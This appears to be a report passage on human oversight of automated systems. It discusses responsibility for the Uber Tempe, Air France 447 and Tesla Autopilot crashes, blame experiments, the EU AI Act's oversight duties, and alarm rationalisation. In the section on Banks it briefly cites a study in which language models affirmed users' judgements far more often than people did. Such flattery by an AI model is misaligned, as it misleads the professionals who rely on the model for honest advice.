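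The philosopher Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), considered machines that go on learning while in use. Their manufacturers and operators may be unable, even in principle, to predict what they will do. Matthias concluded that neither group could then fairly be blamed or held liable for the result. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility could not cover them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his claim as being that the less direct control people have over a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

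Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps are easy to confuse because both begin with an operator who has little control. The difference is that the operator in a crumple zone takes blame that other people deserve, while in a responsibility gap nobody deserves it. Investigators who suspect a crumple zone should look at the managers and designers. If there is a true gap, they will find nobody at fault there either, and the victims will need compensation from a scheme that does not depend on fault, such as compulsory insurance.

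Cases where no one is responsible may be rarer than Matthias suggests. Like the owner of an unpredictable dog, a company that cannot predict what its machine will do next usually knows this. It may therefore be at fault for using the machine where one bad action could kill someone, or for relying on a bored employee to prevent that action.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She also had to check a screen of diagnostic messages and tag events for engineers to review.

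According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking only to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and relied on the safety driver instead. The company had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

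Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter's account of the crash, the software first alerted her about 0.2 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was less than four metres away.

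An attentive driver would have had much longer to respond. The car was travelling at 45 mph, or 20 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 60 metres to stop, so noticing Herzberg three seconds before impact would have been enough. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

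Soon after the crash, the NTSB reported that Vasquez had told investigators she was monitoring the car's interface and using neither of her phones. In its final report, the NTSB rejected this account and named her distraction by her personal phone as the probable cause. It also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency is a plausible explanation, but Vasquez had been supervising the car for only 19 minutes that evening, so a long watch could not have caused it. It may have developed over many earlier trips in which the car rarely needed her.

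The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively and having no adequate way to counter complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, while its competitor Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). A second person could have watched the road and would probably have noticed the driver looking at her phone.

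Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation, and the Superior Court of Arizona, Maricopa County's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also requires her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses.

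Uber never faced criminal charges and quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF (2019). After reviewing the case, the Yavapai County Attorney's office announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

Vasquez meets the conditions for blame fairly well. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and ignorance of the system as factors. She had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and she did not need to look at her phone. She is therefore a poor example of an operator who is blamed without having had control. Elish's idea fits the legal outcome better, since only she was prosecuted, although the investigators found serious faults in the company that put her in the car.

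The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. This helps keep safety investigations separate from disputes over compensation. It also means a victim's lawyers have to prove an organisation's failings again from other evidence, while a few seconds of video may be enough to show an operator's lapse.

### Four minutes on Air France 447

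Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's Pitot probes, the tubes on the fuselage that measure airspeed, while the captain was taking his scheduled rest. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed, and two copilots had to fly by hand, at night, at 35,000 feet. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published this sequence in its final report in 2012:

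| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat took control and pulled the nose up; a stall warning sounded briefly, twice |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot announced that they had lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display became valid again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously; the flying pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling up |
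| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned; the warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The flying pilot pushed the nose down, and the stall warning started again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The computers treated their readings of that angle as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. He could easily have concluded that he had made things worse.

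One can make a strong case against the pilots. One of them recognised within seconds that the speed readings had failed, yet neither called for the procedure that covers this. The aircraft responded properly to the controls until their own inputs took it outside its normal range of flight, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA described the original failure as a "simple" loss of airspeed information, and judged that the corrections the other copilot called out would have been enough in the short term. The pilots never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

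It is more doubtful that they had the chance to do better. Both had done a simulator exercise with unreliable airspeed the previous winter, but neither had trained for it at high altitude or practised flying by hand there. The pilot at the controls had made one landing in the previous 30 days, fewer than the average of 3.4 among the long-haul captains whom Haslbeck tested. No message on the cockpit's fault display clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed. The BEA also found that other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the same procedure, and that nobody had identified and corrected this. Those crews survived, so skipping the procedure can't fully explain the crash, but competent pilots evidently made that mistake often.

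The BEA concluded that the safety model itself had failed. Designers had assumed that a surprised crew would keep control, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. Instead, the initial loss of control prevented the diagnosis, so both safeguards failed.

The French courts took 17 years to convict Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. That court found them imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports.

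On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the appeal court, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Its summary of the faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four by Airbus:

- It did not have the cockpit display show a message explaining the cause of the failure.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure that would have helped the crew, although experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
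- It classed the failure as "major" instead of "dangerous", which kept aircraft flying that the higher rating could have grounded.
- It was slow to pass on what it knew to the airlines.

The court found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made poor use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths, and it rejected the argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

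The two courts disagreed mainly about causation, which is likely to be hard to prove in any prosecution of an organisation. A pilot's movement of the control stick is the last act before a stall, so its effect is easy to trace, but a training plan affects an accident only through what other people later do. A defence lawyer can always argue that a better crew would have coped.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the appeal court as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This goes further than the evidence in the BEA's report, which describes serious errors by the crew as well as the reasons for them. The pilots had died and were not on trial, so the court did not have to measure their share of the responsibility. SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) welcomed the judgment on behalf of France's airline pilots, and the president of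 the victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the crew.

The judgment is not final. Airbus (2026) objects that it contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the prosecution's earlier submissions. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, and that a lawyer for the families thinks a third full hearing of the evidence is possible.

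Elish's account predicts that blame will settle on the crew, and for many years it largely did. The convictions show that a court can shift blame to the organisations, given enough time, money and persistence by the victims' families. The fines amounted to a few minutes of either company's revenue.

### A jury divides the fault

Criminal courts decide whether each defendant is guilty, and several can be guilty of the same death. A US civil jury often has to divide fault into percentages that add up to 100. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla, which made his car's automation.

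On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought the total award against Tesla to nearly $243 million, even though Tesla bore the smaller share of the fault.

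Tesla tried to overturn the award (Fortune, 2025), arguing that the verdict would discourage innovation and harm road safety. District judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, which represents businesses, objects that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard.

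The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury considered the driver primarily responsible. But a company can bear the smaller share of the fault for a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The Foundation separately disputes the jury's finding that Tesla behaved that badly.

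McGee, like Vasquez, was looking for or at a phone instead of watching the road. The jury's decision suggests that a driver's obvious carelessness may not protect the manufacturer if jurors also hear evidence about the design.

### How people divide blame in experiments

To test whether people blame operators too readily, researchers have described crashes to volunteers and asked who was at fault. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used stories about cars with two drivers, one in charge and another who could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

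In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course until the second wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. Both were at fault, and participants blamed the machine less than the person. This fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, but only for shared mistakes.

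In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing whether the blame is fair. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed the driver most. They seem to have given the driver's reduced ability little weight.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) ran four experiments in which a total of 1,045 people judged equivalent crashes caused by either the driver or the automation. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly, put more blame on the automation and its creators, and thought the victims should receive more compensation. This was partly because these crashes provoked stronger negative feelings.

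The results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Du asked about crashes with one clear cause, whereas the bias against people in Awad's experiment appeared when the person and the machine had both failed. People may be angrier at a machine than at a person when either causes a crash alone, but angrier at the person when both are at fault. The studies still disagree about crashes with a single cause, where Awad and colleagues found no comparable bias against machines.

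None of this shows what a court would do. Participants read a short account of an accident and learn only what the researchers choose to include. If the account leaves out the staffing, the training and the company's earlier warnings, blaming the person in the driver's seat may be the best judgement available. An experiment that gave those facts to only some participants would show whether the bias persists when people know them.

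### When "the system told me" is an excuse

The term "moral crumple zone" describes a real injustice, but operators can also exploit the idea. A nurse who sees that a patient is struggling to breathe cannot defend herself by saying that the monitor read normal. She had evidence independent of the monitor, knew that monitors fail, and was free to call a physician. Operators with those advantages still have a duty to use them, and patients and passengers depend on them to do so.

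Relying on the machine is a much better excuse when it was the operator's only source of information, or when the employer penalised people for overruling it. The excuse is weakest for someone who had stopped checking because checking was tedious. Complacency falls between these cases. Losing concentration is less of a choice than picking up a phone, but someone who knows about the danger can still resist it to some extent. Employers have good reason to plan for complacency because it affects capable people predictably.

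Experiments on medical liability suggest that following a machine's advice can protect people from blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI recommended a treatment and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected unusual advice in favour of standard care got no similar protection.

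In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in the case of a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the radiologist's disadvantage.

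A radiologist who knew of these results would have a personal reason to agree with the machine even when it was probably wrong, which would make the second check less independent and less useful. The results also show why courts need to know a system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. An ignored alert looks damning by itself, but much less so if 98 of every 100 such alerts were false.

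Companies have a similar excuse, that the operator was supposed to be watching. The same conditions apply to it. An employer can fairly be blamed if it knew that people are bad at watching, could have changed the job, and had time to do so, even if a contract makes the operator responsible.

### Records that show who had control

After an accident, investigators can test each side's account only if somebody kept the right records. These would answer most of the questions about knowledge, control and opportunity:

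| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| What could the operator see? | Time-stamped copies of the displays, prompts and alerts |
| Who or what was in control? | Changes of mode, the operator's inputs, and any actions the machine blocked or could not take |
| What else did the operator have to do? | Every alert and message that shift, with the time each took |
| Could someone else have helped? | Rosters, breaks, and requests for more staff |
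| Had the operator kept the necessary skills? | Training and recent unaided practice |
| Could the operator stop the system safely? | Earlier interventions, and how managers treated the people who made them |
| Who already knew about the weakness? | Incident reports, risk assessments and the replies to them |

Even a good recorder can omit important data. The flight recorder on Air France 447 stored the speeds shown on the left display and the standby instrument, but not those on the right display, where the flying pilot sat. Investigators estimated that his display was wrong for at most 61 seconds, but they had no direct record of the speed he saw.

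Logs can also bias an inquiry towards the operator. A camera in a test car records the driver's every glance, while the managers' decision to remove the second driver may leave only a line in a budget. Investigators who start with the most detailed record will therefore learn most about the person nearest the accident. In the Air France case, crews' reports of earlier incidents helped correct this bias by showing what the airline could have known before June 2009.

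The company being investigated often holds the records. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla, in the Benavides case, had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car. Tesla denied hiding anything. An operator facing prosecution probably can't afford such an expert, so an independent body would need to secure the logs and rosters soon after an accident, before anyone knows whose case they will help.

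## What does the law ask of human overseers, and can they do it?

Courts decide after an accident whether an operator had the knowledge, the control and a fair chance to prevent it. A legislature can instead require companies to give operators all three in advance. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attempts this for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and the safety components of electricity, gas and water supplies. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market (such as a firm that makes sepsis software), or on the deployer, which uses it (such as a hospital that runs the software).

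### What the provider must design

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text with amendments up to July 2026, sets out the provider's duties on oversight. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A maker of sepsis software might build in a display of the test results behind each warning, and specify that a nurse should review every warning before anyone calls a physician.

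Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first column below summarises them, and the other columns set out what research on operators suggests each would require.

| The overseer must be able to | Time | Information | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Time to check cases without an alert | Local rates of misses and false alarms | Knowledge of how the system tends to fail | Permission to spend working time on checks |
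| (b) stay aware of automation bias | Time to look at the evidence before agreeing | Evidence that the machine has not filtered | Enough skill to form a separate view | No penalty for disagreeing |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | Time to ask what lies behind a score | How often such an output is right | Training in what the score measures | Access to the patient, the plant or the raw data |
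| (d) disregard, override or reverse the output | A gap between the output and its effect | The likely result of each choice | Ability to do the task unaided | Freedom to refuse without asking a manager |
| (e) intervene, or stop the system safely | More time than the fault needs to cause harm | The current state of the process | Recent practice at taking over | A control that really stops the system |

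Clause (b) is unusual in naming a psychological effect, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the effect. The errors of the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial suggest that awareness is a weak protection. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and context that cause the bias. A provider could satisfy a narrow reading of the clause with a warning in the manual, even if the hospital gave each physician four minutes per case.

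Clauses (d) and (e) depend most on overseers having enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how much. An override is useless if the machine acts before a person can judge what it is doing, which was Bainbridge's objection to having people supervise fast computers. The "stop" button in clause (e) must halt the system "in a safe state". That is straightforward for software that reads X-rays, since a radiologist can take over, but much harder for a chemical process, where an abrupt halt can itself be dangerous.

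Paragraph 5 is stricter, but applies only to systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who copies the first adds no protection. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider requiring two reviewers disproportionate, although a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest.

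### What the deployer must staff

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, including employers, that use high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and report serious incidents. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

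Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no limit on alerts per person and no minimum time for each decision. A hospital could meet the first three requirements by appointing an experienced nurse, training her well and letting her overrule the software, and still overload her with an alert every two minutes. "Necessary support" might be read to require a second nurse, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

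The Act also does not explain how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. The deployer's duty arguably continues after the assignment, because it must assign people who have the competence, and someone who has lost it no longer qualifies. But Article 26 does not require periodic tests or practice without the AI, so employers and inspectors may not find out when an overseer's skills have lapsed. Pilots and reactor operators work under rules that do require recent practice.

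In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to relax a related duty, which had required every provider and deployer to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now need only take measures to support that understanding, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

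Article 26 also obliges deployers to keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a slow investigation, since the French inquiry into Air France 447 took three years to reach its final report. The logs also may not record how busy the overseer was. An employer that wanted to show its staff had a fair chance of overseeing the system would need to keep rosters and training records too.

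### When the duties begin, and where they do not apply

The duties for high-risk systems are not binding yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the standards, guidance and national authorities were late. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

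| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to the design |

The exemption for older systems covers new units of an existing model as well as those already in use. Suppose a manufacturer first sells an AI patient monitor in June 2028. A private hospital could buy a new unit of the same model in 2035, and neither party would have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 as long as the design had not changed significantly. Medical-device law would still apply. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption before then.

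Much of the work in transport falls outside the two articles. Aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and cars come under separate EU laws, listed in section B of the same annex, and only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply to them directly. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. The EU intends to add requirements to the separate laws that match Articles 8 to 15, which include the provider's duty to design for oversight but not the deployer's duty to staff it. The omission may matter little for airlines, which already have detailed rules on who may fly a plane. But a factory that installs an AI safety system on a press might have only general workplace law to follow on who should watch the system and what training they need.

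The Act also probably doesn't cover simple alarms. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that follows rules written by people, such as a bedside monitor that sounds whenever the heart rate passes 130. Most of the alarms that exhaust intensive-care nurses could therefore fall outside it.

### The unfinished standard

Phrases such as "effectively overseen" are too vague to test a product against, so the EU relies on technical standards to make them specific. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission cited the first standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

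The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has reached the public draft stage. Germany's standards body published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that its drafters know the problems well. It has headings on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in time. It also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event, which are very different jobs for an operator.

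No heading in the draft covers maintaining an overseer's skill, although a passage on it could appear under another heading. This may be because the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI. A manufacturer can test whether a display encourages people to defer to the machine, but it has much less influence over whether a hospital in another country still lets its physicians practise unaided five years later.

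The duty could be demanding or empty, depending on how compliance is tested. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance checks cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but finding out whether those staff notice the machine's errors takes an experiment with planted errors and a realistic workload. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least make it harder to rely on a warning label.

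Whoever writes the standard will largely decide how much of this evidence is enough. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the standards organisations more open about how they write the standards.

### Could a duty of oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He argued that such policies can be worse than useless. In his view, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency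 can adopt it without fixing it, and the official using it takes the blame when it fails.

Green wanted to put the burden of proof on the institution rather than remove people from the process. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

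His first step is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. An official who predicts reoffending may wait years to learn whether the prediction was right, and never learns what a person kept in jail would have done. A nurse who doubts a monitor can look at the patient. The three reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes, so people can sometimes correct a machine very well. But that case supports his second step. Omnilert cited the quick cancellation to defend a design that sends out many false alarms, although armed police had still handcuffed a teenager.

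One reply is that people in a process may serve purposes other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, including keeping a system going in an emergency, giving reasons to the person affected, and slowing a decision down. A clerk who doesn't improve accuracy may still be useful if a claimant needs someone to explain a refusal. The reply has less force in a control room, where preventing harm is almost the only purpose. *Humans in the Loop* also criticises lawmakers for adding a person without saying what the person is for, which is close to Green's view.

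Laux gave another answer in a 2023 paper on "institutionalised distrust". He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and proposes the same kinds of limits that constitutions place on officials: duties to give reasons, limited terms, collective decisions and review by other people. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct a single report in real time, a developer might look for declining accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to have the model retrained. The later layers can catch problems that are invisible in any one case, such as the failing AI in the heart-sound trial, but they can't undo harm that a mistake has already caused.

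These replies accept much of Green's evidence and propose changing the conditions around the overseer. The AI Act partly follows this approach. It requires oversight in addition to accuracy and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully offer a human check in their place. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement also has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. Green's objection applies more strongly to EU data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That gives companies a reason to add a person, though regulators do not accept a token one. The AI Act does not include Green's central demand for proof, before a system goes into use, that its overseers can do the job. The final wording of the standard's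 part on testing may require some of that proof.

### Overseers have colleagues

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects to picturing oversight as one person facing one machine, as both Green and the Act do. She draws on research in organisations to argue that expertise exists in working relationships. If so, an overseer's ability to catch errors depends on relations with fellow professionals, developers and the people the decisions affect.

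Several cases fit this well. The Duke nurses depended on their relations with physicians, and the Kenwood principal did not know what colleagues had decided. People under GPS supervision in China could not correct an official's misreading, because they never heard the reasoning. Full compliance with Article 14 might leave the problem unsolved in each case.

Banks worries that AI will weaken these relationships, because professionals who get confident answers from a machine may stop asking colleagues for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did. That is a reason for concern about physicians who consult chatbots, but it has little bearing on a trackside detector. The essay also includes no data on whether closer working relationships help overseers catch more errors.

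Her view also partly conflicts with the case for independent checks. Two reviewers who discuss every image will come to share each other's mistakes, which is why the Act makes them confirm a face match separately. An employer could get the benefits of both discussion and independent checks by asking reviewers to record their own judgements before discussing an image.

### Britain takes the blame off the person in the seat

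Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, counts a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Uber car in Tempe would have failed this test, since the company relied on Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road.

When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". This person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator instead. The user must still be fit to drive, because the car can issue a "transition demand" to take over. The car must give the user enough time to do so, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if nobody responds. The immunity ends when that time runs out. A licensed operating company must take responsibility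 for overseeing cars that have no user-in-charge.

This moves the blame to the party that can change the design, and removes the impossible job of watching a car that almost never fails. But drivers can still get out of practice, and someone who has driven by hand twice in a year may understand a transition demand perfectly and still handle an icy road badly. Much of the Act still awaits detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for full implementation, and brought forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026.

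### At sea, somebody must remain the master

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, has taken nearly the opposite course for autonomous ships. While drafting a code for these ships, its member states agreed that each one should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may be ashore, depending on the technology and whether anyone is aboard, but should have the means to intervene when necessary.

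When one person is responsible, it is clear whom the coastguard should call and who can order a change of course. This arrangement could also create a moral crumple zone if the master has full legal responsibility but works from a screen in an office over a poor satellite link. The condition about means to intervene will protect masters from this only if those means include enough time and a current picture of the ship. Ships often allow more of both than cars do, because a large vessel on the open sea may have many minutes to avoid another.

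The code is to begin as voluntary guidance. In June 2025, the organisation's safety committee agreed on a timetable for adopting this version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032.

### Nuclear staffing as a claim to be proved

US nuclear law is more specific about human oversight than the AI Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard rule requires a site with one operating reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. Whenever the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls.

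Those numbers suit large, older reactors, and companies with newer designs have asked for fewer people. NuScale designed a plant that runs up to twelve small reactors from one control room. In 2021 the commission accepted its case for a crew of three licensed operators, which it had based on trials with crews in a simulator. This comes closer than any other regime to what Green asked for, because the company had to show evidence of how well people performed before it could rely on them.

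In October 2024 the commission proposed to build this flexibility into Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. A company would justify its staffing by analysing what people have to do. Where a reactor can reach a safe state without human action, operators could work under a simpler licence, though somebody would still have to monitor the plant and be able to shut it down. Congress gave the commission until the end of 2027 to finish the rules. The approach is sensible if the analysis correctly identifies which failures need no human help, but if it is wrong, the operators who have to step in will be those with the least demanding training and the least practice.

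The United States has no comparable rules for remote assistance to driverless cars. When Senator Markey reported on the seven companies in March 2026, no federal standard set how quickly an agent must respond, how many cars one agent may serve, what training or driving licence the agent needs, or how often a company may get the answers wrong. Each company sets its own rules, though federal regulators can order a recall if a car proves defective. In Austin, that left Waymo to decide how to word the question about the school bus, how to train the person who answered it, and how the car would respond to a "no".

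## Which changes to work and design keep operators able to intervene?

Employers and designers can change most of the conditions that leave operators unable to intervene. Waymo, for example, could reword its question about school buses without waiting for a federal standard. But every change has drawbacks, and some changes are supported by much better evidence than others.

### Cutting the number of alarms

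The best-developed remedy for overload is alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews a plant's alarms, keeps those that require an operator to act, and records why each one exists. Two documents set the usual targets: EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* explains that people add an alarm each time they realise part of a process could go badly wrong, until there are so many that they overload the control room in an emergency.

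IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, combines the targets:

| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
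| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The first target is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. Norfolk Southern's analyst had 300 alerts in twelve hours, or about four every ten minutes. These targets are for process plants, however, rather than railways.

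Many plants have had far more alarms than recommended. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives average rates of 900 to 2,000 alarms a day in different industries, against a recommended 144. It also describes a petrochemical plant with about one alarm a minute, where nine alarms caused 85% of the alarm activity and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. The alarm rate fell by 26%, and the number of alarms that were permanently on fell from 30 to 8.

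That still left more than seven alarms every ten minutes. Silencing the nine worst alarms completely would have cut the rate to about 1.5, so the plant either could not fix them or fixed them only in part. The IChemE guidance suggests that existing plants usually start with such "bad actors", because a full review takes experts from several disciplines a lot of time. A team can estimate the benefit in advance by applying its proposed changes to the previous month's alarm record.

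Removing alarms can also leave operators with less information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may require cutting alarms tenfold, and that organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing.

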